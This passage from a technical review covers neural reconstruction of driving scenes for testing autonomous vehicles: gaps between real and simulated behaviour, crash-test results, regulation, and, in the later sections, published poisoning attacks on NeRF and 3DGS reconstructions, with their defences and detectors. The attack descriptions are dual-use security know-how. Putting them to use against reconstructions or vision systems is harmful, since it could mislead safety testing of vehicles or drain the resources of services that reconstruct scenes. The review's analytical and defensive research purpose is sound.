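The reconstruction starts from a driving log, often about 20 seconds long. The log contains images from several cameras, the recording car's poses and usually distances from LiDAR, a laser scanner. It must also include a 3D box around every other vehicle in every frame. A traffic simulator needs the moving vehicles, which methods that remove distractors would discard, so it models the street and each vehicle separately.

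A moving car breaks the assumption of a static scene only in street coordinates. In coordinates attached to the car, its doors and bumpers stay where they are. If the car's box has centre **p**(t) and orientation R(t) at time t, a point **x** in the street has the car coordinates

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{car}} = R(t)^T(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}(t))$$

Suppose the centre of a car is 10 metres along a straight street in one frame and 25 metres along it in a later one. Its front bumper is at 12 metres and then at 27, but in coordinates centred on the car, it is at 2 metres both times. The program can therefore use every image of the car to fit a single model of it. To render a frame, the program puts each vehicle's model back in its box and combines it with the street along every camera ray.

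Engineers can now change the traffic in a reconstructed street by editing the box around each vehicle. They can delete a car, park it across the lane or send it into oncoming traffic. Moving the box is enough for rigid vehicles but not for pedestrians, whose legs also move inside it.

To simulate LiDAR, the simulator must predict a distance for each ray instead of a colour, and also predict which laser pulses never return. One way to estimate the distance is to average the distances to the centres of the ellipsoids that the ray crosses. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AETHER* that this average is biased where a ray skims a surface. Suppose a scanner 2 metres above the road sends out a ray that meets the road 20 metres ahead. A flat ellipsoid centred 19 metres ahead may cover that spot, and using its centre makes the distance a metre too short. AETHER, a 3DGS simulator, instead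 treats the ellipsoids as pieces of a plane and calculates where the ray crosses that plane.

On PandaSet recordings, the median LiDAR error was about 8 centimetres for AETHER and 9 for SplatAD, which both use 3DGS, and 20 for NeuRAD, which uses a NeRF. The root-mean-square errors were 2.9, 3.8 and 7.5 metres respectively, so a minority of rays had very large errors.

NeuRAD and UniSim, both from 2023, were the leading early systems. Both store the scene in hash grids like those of Instant-NGP, according to *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024). NeuRAD also imitates sensor effects, such as the widening of laser beams and the distortion caused by a camera reading its image row by row.

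Most current simulators use 3DGS because it renders faster. *HUGSIM* (2024) offers more than 400 scenarios based on over 70 recorded sequences. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source platform, connects driving software to simulated sensors, traffic and vehicle physics. By default it gets its images from NuRec, NVIDIA's 3DGS reconstruction software. In November 2026, *Lao Siji* (2026) used AlpaSim and HUGSIM to test driving software adapted from the program openpilot.

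Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, describe the closed loop as four repeated steps:

1. The renderer produces camera images for the test car's current position.
2. The driving software plans a path from those images.
3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A vehicle model calculates where the car goes next.

The loop can amplify a rendering error. If an artefact makes the software steer slightly away from the recorded path, the next images show the street from a position that the recording covers less well, and they may contain more artefacts.

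### The real-to-simulation gap

The real-to-simulation gap is the difference between how driving software behaves on real input and on rendered input from the same scene. Unlike image quality, it depends on the software being tested as well as the simulator.

A detector can behave differently on photographs and renderings even when its average scores on them are equal. Suppose it finds 80 of 100 cars in photographs and 80 of the same 100 in renderings. If it misses a different 20 each time, its behaviour has changed for 40 cars. Lindström and colleagues therefore measured detection agreement as well as accuracy. They scored the detections from renderings as if those from photographs were the truth, did the reverse, and averaged the two scores.

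They used NeuRAD to reconstruct scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and held back some photographs for comparison. They left out night and heavy rain because no driving renderer of the time could handle lens flare and spray. They tested FCOS3D, PETR and BEVFormer, which locate objects in 3D, on 111 scenes. They also tested MapTRv2, which draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings.

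The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. Lindström and colleagues trained each program further on a mixture of photographs and NeRF renderings before measuring the scores in the last two columns.

| Program | Photographs | Renderings | Gap | Photographs, after fine-tuning | Renderings, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
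| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 64.9 | 56.0 |

PETR and BEVFormer performed equally well on photographs, but the gap between results on photographs and on reconstructed images was twice as large for PETR. Agreement between detections on the two kinds of image ranged from 46 out of 100 for FCOS3D to 77 for BEVFormer. A simulator that is adequate for one program may therefore be useless for another.

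Fine-tuning narrowed every gap. An alternative that needs less computation, using a network to add NeRF-like artefacts to ordinary photographs, worked even better for BEVFormer, raising its score on renderings to 33.0. But fine-tuning changes the software under test. PETR's score on photographs fell by 3.5 points, and by more with the alternative method. A developer who fine-tunes a program for the simulator has to put that same version on the road, because the test results may not hold for the original.

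Lindström and colleagues also compared agreement with image scores and found the strongest links with LPIPS and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of network features in a set of rendered images with those in a set of real ones. A lower FID is better, and it can be computed without a photograph from the same position.

AETHER provides the newest comparable results. Li and colleagues used 17 scenes released with HUGSIM to test UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a path from camera images and also output the objects they detect. The table gives mAP on the recorded path and three metres to the side, where no photographs exist for comparison.

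| Images | FID, on path | UniAD, on path | UniAD, 3 m off | VAD, on path | VAD, 3 m off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 38.0 | – | 20.2 | – |
| UniSim, re-implemented (NeRF) | 136.4 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| NeuroNCAP (NeRF) | 40.4 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| HUGSIM (3DGS) | 37.4 | 24.1 | 19.7 | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| OmniRe (3DGS) | 47.2 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| AETHER (3DGS with repair) | 16.9 | 26.5 | 24.2 | 17.0 | 14.9 |

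Even with the best renderer, UniAD lost 30% of its mAP and VAD 16%. AETHER extends OmniRe with a network that repairs the rendered images. This lowered FID from 47.2 to 16.9 and raised VAD's mAP by more than half, but hardly changed UniAD's. Better-looking images therefore do not guarantee a smaller gap, although image quality and the gap are related on average.

### Crash tests in a NeRF

NeuroNCAP takes its name from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 nuScenes sequences, reconstructed them with NeuRAD and removed all moving traffic. They then put one vehicle back so that the test car would collide with it after about four seconds if the test car kept its speed and steering. The vehicle stood in the lane, came head-on or crossed from the side. Each scenario ran 100 times with small random changes.

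A run without a collision scores 5 points. Otherwise the score depends on the impact speed vᵢ and on vᵣ, the impact speed if the software had done nothing:

$$\text{score} = 4 \cdot \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

Slowing from an expected impact at 10 metres per second to one at 4 therefore earns 2.4 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD with and without a correction step, which shifts the planned path away from places where the network predicts an obstacle. UniAD normally includes this step and VAD does not. They also tested a simple rule that ignores the planned path. Under this rule, the car keeps a constant speed and brakes when the network detects an object ahead that is within two metres to either side and less than two seconds away. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

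| Driving method | Stationary vehicle | Head-on | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, without correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| VAD, without correction | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| UniAD, with correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD, with correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

Braking alone cannot prevent the head-on collisions, so the car must also steer. These results are for 2023 planners. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a head-on score of 2.38 for a later model, which is higher than the 1.44 for VAD with correction but still less than half of the maximum.

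### How many of the crashes came from the renderer?

In the stationary-vehicle scenario, the braking rule used detections from rendered images and avoided more than 90% of the crashes, so the networks usually detected the obstacle. Missed detections can therefore explain only a small part of UniAD's 87.8% crash rate. In the other two scenarios the rule crashed every time, so its results there can't be used to judge detection.

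Ljungbergh and colleagues also measured how often the networks detected the inserted vehicle. They counted a detection if the predicted position overlapped the true one or if its centre was within two metres of it. At distances of 5 to 25 metres, UniAD detected the vehicle in 83% to 98% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. VAD did about as well except for crossing vehicles 15 to 25 metres away, where it detected 64%. Many of these vehicles were outside the area VAD covers.

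Their third check compared the software's results on photographs and renderings of the original drives. UniAD's nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with the accuracy of position, size and speed, was 0.490 on photographs and 0.489 on renderings. VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. UniAD's planned path over the next three seconds was on average 1.16 metres from the human driver's with photographs and 1.24 metres with renderings.

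AETHER's results are much less favourable to the same renderer, with UniAD losing two thirds of its mAP. The scenes and scores differ, though. Ljungbergh and colleagues left out pedestrians and anything more than 30 metres away, and their score gives less weight to missed objects. Their comparison of paths can also hide differences, because two plans can be equally far from the human path on opposite sides of it. Li and colleagues compared the plans directly and found that UniAD's plans from NeuroNCAP's renderings were on average 0.8 metres from its plans based on photographs. For VAD, the average was 0.9 metres.

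Correct detections also don't show that the planning part of the network was unaffected. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would shift a network's output by a set amount. The location of the changes shows which parts of the image the network relies on. They compared these locations in real images and generated copies, using ten image generators and three driving-perception systems. How closely the outputs matched was at most weakly related to how closely the locations matched. They tested diffusion models instead of radiance fields, but the same mismatch could occur with a NeRF. A network might derive the right steering angle from the lane markings in a photograph, but from an artefact in the sky in a NeRF's rendering of the same scene.

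The planners probably caused most of the crashes into stationary vehicles. The share of head-on and side collisions caused by rendering is less certain, because nobody can safely film a real car on the same collision course for comparison.

### Leaving the recorded path

A car's cameras all travel along nearly the same line, so the log records little about how the street looks from one lane over. Some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van, may not appear in it. The model has also learned each surface's colour only from the directions in which the cameras recorded it.

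Depth errors that were invisible on the path start to matter too. An object straight ahead grows in the image as the car approaches but barely moves sideways, so its depth is hard to determine. Suppose a road sign is 20 metres ahead and the model puts a slightly larger one at 22 metres. With a focal length of 800 pixels, moving the camera sideways by b metres should shift the sign by 800b/20 pixels, but the rendered sign shifts by 800b/22. The error is

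$$800\,b\left(\frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{22}\right) \approx 3.6\,b \text{ pixels}$$

This is zero on the recorded path, about 4 pixels after one metre and 11 after three.

Lindström and colleagues measured the effect with programs fine-tuned on NeRF-like images. When they shifted the viewpoint two metres sideways, BEVFormer's detection agreement fell from 77 to 60 and MapTRv2's mAP fell from 59.2 to 39.6. Some of this drop may be due to the unusual viewpoint rather than the rendering. Views from the edge of the road are rare in training data, so a program might also do badly on a real photograph taken there. When they rotated the cameras by 90 degrees, MapTRv2's mAP in unfamiliar places was 5.2. Training on rotated renderings raised it to 17.3, although the test images were no better.

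Newer methods still lose quality within a lane's width of the recorded path. In PandaSet, *ReconDreamer#* (2026), which combines reconstruction with generated views, had an FID of 12.8 on the path, 52.7 two metres from it and 63.8 at three metres. Its predecessor had an FID of 71.7 at three metres. *WildCity* (2026) found that all the methods it compared got worse at one, three and five metres. The two existing 3DGS methods produced blur, broken road surfaces and floaters.

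FID gives good scores to plausible pictures, so a sign in the wrong place barely worsens the score if it looks like a sign. A real photograph from the shifted position is a better check. *Para-Lane* (2025) provides recordings from parallel lanes and uses them to test NeRF and 3DGS methods. It describes the dataset as the first real-world one of its kind.

AETHER instead limits how far the test car may stray from the recorded path. For each driving program, Li and colleagues find the largest sideways distance up to which its detection score stays at least 90% of its score on the path. This was three metres for UniAD and two for VAD. They trust a moment in the simulation if the car is within that distance and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one.

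Across four planners and 55 scenes, 78% of moments were trusted, but only 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened at one. The share was 51% for VAD. Trust is judged relative to renderings on the path, where UniAD had already lost 30% of its mAP, so the rendering at a trusted moment can still differ considerably from reality.

### False failures and false passes

A false failure is a crash in simulation that would not happen on the road. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) showed in *RECAST* that rendering can easily change the outcome. They placed one other car in each of nine reconstructed streets and had it cut in, approach or stand still. The planner, the starting positions and the other car's controller were the same in every comparison. When they rendered the car with Street Gaussians, a 3DGS method, from images that showed only some of its sides, 12 of 54 runs had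 no collisions. The number rose to 34 when they replaced it with a complete car generated from one photograph.

The missing or distorted sides of the first car probably caused the planner's errors. Two other generators gave 33 and 30 collision-free runs on the same streets, so the improvement did not depend on one generator. But Zhao and colleagues had no photographs of these encounters. The generated cars might be easier to recognise than real ones, in which case some of the 34 successes were false.

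Li and colleagues measured a smaller effect over whole drives. Turning off AETHER's image repair changed whether a collision occurred in 10% of runs with UniAD and 15% of runs with another planner, TransFuser. Repeating runs with no changes altered that outcome in 5% of cases for UniAD and 6% for TransFuser. VAD completed 42% of its route with repair and 10% without it.

False failures can also come from the traffic. If other cars replay the log, they will drive into a test car that brakes earlier than the recorded one did. In 656 runs in AETHER, replayed traffic caused 195 collisions that were not the planner's fault, nearly all from behind. With traffic that reacts, there were nine such collisions. The number of collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly. The AlpaSim results in *Lao Siji* use replayed traffic.

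A false pass is a clean run in a situation where the software would crash on a real road. It can happen when the reconstruction leaves out a hazard. A strip of torn tyre covers few pixels, so training may blur it into the road. Simulators usually detect collisions by checking whether labelled boxes overlap, so if nobody drew a box around the tyre, the test car drives through it without penalty. A floater can also produce a false pass by making the software brake before reaching a hazard it would not otherwise have detected.

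Omitted conditions similarly limit a whole test programme. NeuroNCAP has no pedestrians and no rain, so it cannot test whether software stops for a pedestrian in the rain. Traffic signs can also disappear. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a detector missed signs in rendered views even though they were clearly visible in the real photographs. Missed signs might never affect the result of a test that counts only collisions.

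False passes are harder to find than false crashes because engineers usually investigate crashes. Suppose software would crash in 20 of 1,000 real situations. The simulator fails to show the hazard in five of these, and its artefacts cause false crashes in 29 of the safe situations, so it produces 44 crashes in total. Engineers can replay all 44 and discard the 29 false ones. They have little reason to replay the other 956 runs, which include the five missed crashes.

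### Generated streets

A generative world model produces video using what it learned from many other drives, instead of reconstructing one street. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) starts from a single camera image and a simplified map of lanes and boxes, then generates the following frames as the test car moves. A text prompt can change the weather or time of day, and editing the first image can add an unusual animal.

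NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec by running the same driving software with each in AlpaSim, on 501 scenes. Four versions of the software ranked in the same order by number of incidents in both simulators. NVIDIA treats this as evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world, but the test is weak. It compared OmniDreams with NuRec rather than with real driving, and it counted incidents only within four metres of the recorded path. Three of the four versions were the same program with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict, and the fourth was built from OmniDreams.

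Near the recorded path, videos from NuRec and OmniDreams looked about equally realistic, but NuRec's got worse much faster as the car moved away. OmniDreams' videos get worse as a run goes on. Their Fréchet video distance, the video counterpart of FID, rose from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268 in the last five. OmniDreams also needs much more computing power than NuRec. The streets it invents can look convincing, which makes a false pass or a false failure harder to recognise.

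Developers increasingly combine reconstruction with generation. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* recommends using reconstructions of real drives together with generated variations in weather, lighting and rare events. NuRec has an optional repair network based on *Difix3D+*. Such repairs need to be tested with the driving software itself. In AETHER, with the released Difix network, UniAD's detection score fell to 69% of its on-path value less than a metre from the path. With AETHER's own repair network, trained on driving scenes, the score stayed above 90% of that value out to three metres.

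### What regulators accept

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted global requirements for automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the global technical regulation requires track and road tests as well as virtual ones. It also requires a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. A parallel rule, UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles.

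According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment in the text put to the vote requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For a reconstructed street, those limitations would include how far the simulated car can move from the recorded path before the driving software starts to behave differently, and any weather or road users that the renderer cannot reproduce. An error bound on rendered pixels would not be enough, because it does not limit how much the software's response can change.

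Earlier UN rules for systems that assist a human driver contain an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. Regulators are now considering virtual testing for other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop in May 2026 left safety margins, the treatment of uncertainty and levels of credibility unresolved.

Manufacturers can gather evidence that a simulator is credible by repeating real events in it. *Sim2Val* (2025) did this for an automated car's drives through intersections, bends and stops. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the drive's log and then let the software drive for eight seconds. Measures from the simulations, such as the distance from the lane centre, correlated strongly with the same measures from the real car.

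*Sim2Val* uses the correlation to improve estimates of real performance, with a technique called control variates. Let F be a measurement on the road and G the same measurement in simulation. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{F} = \bar{F}_{\text{paired}} - (\bar{G}_{\text{paired}} - \bar{G}_{\text{all}})$$

Suppose the car's average distance from the lane centre is 12 centimetres in 50 real events and 9 centimetres in simulations of the same events. The simulator therefore underestimates the distance by 3 centimetres on average. If the average over 5,000 simulated events is 8 centimetres, adding this difference gives an estimate of 11 centimetres for the road.

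The correction works only if the paired events are representative of the rest. Fifty uneventful drives, for example, do not show how the simulator errs when a car comes head-on, three metres from the recorded path.

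## Deliberately altered training images

An attack on a reconstruction is a deliberate change to its photographs, training or finished file that makes the result fail in a way the attacker chooses. Researchers call an attack poisoning when it changes the training data. Published attacks have three aims, which need different kinds of access.

| Aim | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Spoil the whole scene | The input photographs and, for the best-studied attacks, the weights of the model that will process them |
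| Plant false content visible from one viewpoint | Control over training or its starting points, or a copy of the finished file to alter and pass on |
| Exhaust computing resources | Only the photographs that somebody uploads for reconstruction |

Attackers who alter photographs usually keep the changes too small to notice. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and attackers typically change each pixel by at most 8 or 16 levels, about 3% or 6% of the range. Random noise of that size largely averages out over many photographs, but an attacker calculates the changes so they all push the model in the same direction.

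### Spoiling the whole scene

Generalisable models, which infer a new scene from a few photographs in a single pass, are convenient to attack because their weights are already trained. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each input pixel affects the rendering. *NeRFool* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) attacked three such models this way on eight real scenes, with four input photographs for each view in most tests. The table shows average PSNR in decibels.

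| Model | Clean photographs | Changes of up to 8 levels | Up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBRNet | 23.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| GNT | 23.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| MVSNeRF | 23.2 | 16.6 | 14.9 |

The smaller change multiplied IBRNet's squared error by eleven. Ordinary Gaussian noise lowered the same model's PSNR by only 3.8 dB in the corruption benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

Fu and colleagues combined the density from altered photographs with the colour from clean ones, and the reverse, to find out which part of the model failed. On an indoor scene, IBRNet's PSNR fell from 28.7 to 17.6 dB with density from the altered photographs but only to 26.7 dB with colour from them, so most of the damage came from errors in geometry. For MVSNeRF, density and colour errors did nearly equal damage on average.

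Changes calculated for one view hardly affected other views, where IBRNet still scored 23.4 dB. A stronger version that took many views into account and also targeted depth lowered IBRNet's average to 13.7 dB.

Meng's *3D Security Alert* describes IL2-NeRF, a 2025 attack on IBRNet and GNT that limits the total change across an image rather than the change to each pixel. The attack produced visible artefacts in renderings of synthetic and real objects. Meng warns that such artefacts could make a car mistake a stop sign for a billboard, but did not test this. *AdvSplat* (2026) extends this kind of attack to feed-forward models that output Gaussians.

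Fu and colleagues tested adversarial training, a defence that adds attacked photographs to the training set. When they used it to pretrain GNT, the average score under attack on four scenes rose from 15.1 to 22.0 dB, while scores on clean photographs fell by 0.4 to 2.2 dB. Using it to fine-tune GNT on each scene worked better. Over eight scenes, the average score under attack rose from 12.4 to 26.9 dB, and the clean score also rose slightly. But fine-tuning needs clean photographs of the scene, and someone who has received altered ones may not have them.

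A scene-specific NeRF has no weights until training starts, so an attacker who alters its training images has to anticipate how the alterations will affect training. *Shielding the Unseen* (2023) alters photographs in this way to protect privacy, so that a NeRF fitted to them fails. Their owner could then publish them without others being able to reconstruct what they show.

### False content from one viewpoint

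Because colour in a neural radiance field can vary with viewing direction, a wrong shape can match every photograph. The same property lets a patch of surface show a false image from one viewpoint and the true image from the others, with no change in density.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IPA-NeRF*, used this to plant false images in NeRFs. Their opening example is a stop sign on a real road that changes from one viewpoint and stays intact from others, but the experiment they describe turns a "no passing" sign into "no parking". An extra module inside the training program repeatedly steers a copy of the model towards the false image, then uses the copy to make small changes to the training photographs, so the attacker has to control the training and can't just submit photographs once.

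They measured the effect on eight synthetic objects, with changes of up to 32 levels and two different false pictures. The table shows average PSNR in decibels.

| Views | Compared with | False picture "Earth" | False picture "Starry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen viewpoint | The false picture | 25.1 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary test views | The true scene | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| Views 13 and 15 degrees away | A normally trained NeRF | 22.4 | 19.4 |

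The false Earth had a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range, so it was easy to recognise. A normally trained NeRF scored 29.8 dB on the test views. The attack with the Earth picture nearly doubled the squared error on those views, although Jiang and colleagues write that the attack works "without impacting other views". Quality fell most in views close to the chosen one, as one would expect if colour changes gradually with direction.

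Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *StealthAttack* on real scenes with fewer training steps, and it was much weaker. On Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, the false object reached 16.0 dB with Nerfacto and 17.6 dB with Instant-NGP, and other views fell to 21.9 and 20.0 dB. A version adapted to 3DGS scored 13.2 dB, the same as with no attack.

Ke and colleagues then designed an attack for 3DGS that adds false points to the initial point cloud along the chosen camera's lines of sight. The points go where other cameras are unlikely to see them, either outside their field of view or behind an object. The result resembles a floater in front of one camera, but it is deliberate. An optional second step adds noise to the other photographs early in training, so that they contradict the false object less. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the false object scored above 25 dB and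 other views lost no more than 3 dB.

| What the attacker changes | False object (dB) | Other views (dB) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 13.2 | 29.5 | 0 of 7 |
| One photograph and the noise | 13.3 | 27.8 | 0 of 7 |
| One photograph and the starting points | 26.0 | 29.4 | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.0 | 27.8 | 7 of 7 |

Editing one photograph failed in every scene because the other photographs outweighed it. Good camera coverage also protected against the full attack. In another set of scenes, the false object scored 29.9 dB at the viewpoints with the least coverage and 17.5 dB at those with the most. The average on the Tanks and Temples scenes was 21.3 dB, below the threshold for success.

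An attacker who has the finished file can alter the scene without the photographs or access to the original training. In *ComplicitSplat*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a 3DGS scene of the kind people share online, render it from chosen directions, change those renderings with an image generator and fine-tune the ellipsoids to match. A car can then look normal from the ground and like bare road from above. The altered scenes misled several object detectors whose weights the attacker did not have. In the group's earlier *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025), a second attack changes the ellipsoids directly to deceive a detector.

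Hull and colleagues also tested two defences, which they re-implemented because neither had public code. Their attack kept 97.5% of its effect against DeGauss, one of the distractor-removal methods in the DF3DV-1K comparison, and 93.9% against *DefenseSplat* (2026), which filters images by frequency. The robust losses used against distractors are of little use here because the attacker supplies a consistent set of renderings. A checksum from the original publisher would reveal changes to the file, provided the publisher is honest.

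### Running up the cost of fitting

3DGS needs more memory and time to fit detailed images because they require more ellipsoids. The original NeRF does not have this weakness because its network has a fixed size. In *Poison-splat*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exploited the weakness in 3DGS by adding faint texture to photographs. The texture has to be consistent between views. When they added it to each photograph separately, 3DGS produced fewer extra ellipsoids.

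With changes of up to 16 levels, one indoor scene grew from 1.5 to 7.1 million ellipsoids. Peak memory rose from 12 to 46 gigabytes, more than many graphics cards have, and training time rose from 25 to 48 minutes. The effect varied widely: a courthouse scene needed only 11% more memory. When the changes were unlimited, and therefore obvious, memory use for a synthetic ship scene rose from 4 to 81 gigabytes.

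Lu and colleagues calculated these changes for standard 3DGS. They also tried the altered photographs on Scaffold-GS, a variant they had not taken into account in the attack. In one scene, the number of ellipsoids more than doubled, but memory rose by only 21% and training time by 7%.

Companies that reconstruct scenes from customers' uploads are the obvious victims. They could smooth every photograph or cap the number of ellipsoids, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *RemedyGS* that both reduce quality. Their method uses one network to detect altered photographs and another to restore them. The table gives averages over the nine Mip-NeRF 360 scenes.

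| Photographs and defence | Ellipsoids (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.2 | 12.1 | 27.5 |
| Attacked, no defence | 7.0 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| Attacked, smoothing | 1.7 | 9.1 | 26.4 |
| Attacked, cap on ellipsoids | 3.8 | 13.2 | 22.6 |
| Attacked, RemedyGS | 2.5 | 10.6 | 27.3 |

The cap gave worse images than no defence because the false texture used up ellipsoids needed for real detail. Smoothing also worsens results for customers who submit unaltered images. On clean images of a synthetic plant, it lowered PSNR from 35.5 to 22.9 dB, while RemedyGS, which leaves most clean images unchanged, scored 34.5 dB.

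*Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that works during training instead. It removes very thin ellipsoids that are visible from few cameras, and penalises fine patterns that run mostly in one direction. On the same nine scenes, it cut memory under attack from 24.4 to 11.5 gigabytes and training time from 41 to 31 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for clean photographs. Image quality recovered less than with RemedyGS. On one scene that both groups tested, PSNR rose from about 27 dB to 29.1 dB with the spectral defence and 31.3 dB with RemedyGS. The spectral defence also removed three quarters of the ellipsoids from a clean bicycle scene, so it does not remove only those added by an attack.

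### Detecting an unknown attack

RemedyGS's detector classified 94% to 99% of images correctly, depending on the dataset, but it had been trained on examples of the same attack. *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that had been given no poisoned examples. Its benchmark has 37 clean scenes and 414 altered versions. The alterations were made with StealthAttack, Poison-splat and two methods that hide a message in a finished model, which the benchmark also counts as poisoning. Detectors are scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random altered scene as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

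| Alteration | Best AUROC | Where the best detector looked |
|---|---|---|
| StealthAttack | 0.78 | Behaviour during training |
| Poison-splat | 0.81 | The finished ellipsoids |
| 3D-GSW (hidden message) | 0.69 | The finished ellipsoids |
| GuardSplat (hidden message) | 0.49 | The finished ellipsoids |

Poison-splat alters the training photographs, but the best detector that examined photographs did no better than guessing. Evidence of the alteration appeared only after 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) had added too many ellipsoids.

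These scores are too low for routine screening. If the best detector were set to catch 95% of the Poison-splat scenes, it would also flag 49% of clean ones. If one upload in a thousand were poisoned, a company would have to investigate nearly 500 clean uploads to find it.

### Access to a robot's map

*IPA-NeRF*, *NeRFool*, *StealthAttack*, *Poison-splat* and *ComplicitSplat* measured rendered images, the computing resources used or the output of object detectors. None showed harm to a working robot or vehicle. Hull and colleagues came closest, by testing object detectors, but they studied only digital scenes and left printed or physical copies to future work.

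An attacker has few ways to alter the training images when a robot maps a building with its own cameras. The photographs go straight from the camera to the training program, so the attacker would have to break into the robot's computer to change them. An attacker with that much control could change the robot's commands directly. The attacker could also put a misleading object in the building, but the photographs would accurately show that object.

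A map built from contributed photographs is more exposed, but mainly to attacks on computing resources, which require only an upload. Planting a false object is harder if the operator computes the starting points and runs the training, since Ke and colleagues' attack never succeeded by changing photographs alone. Honest contributors who photograph the same place make it harder still. Downloaded scene files lack these protections, which matters to developers who test driving software in streets that someone else reconstructed.

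False content could also affect a robot in a way that these image scores do not measure. A planner like Splat-Nav treats ellipsoids as solid, so ellipsoids that an attacker hid from all but one camera would still block the robot's path. A false colour on an existing wall would not change the path unless the robot also used the rendered images to recognise objects or work out its position.
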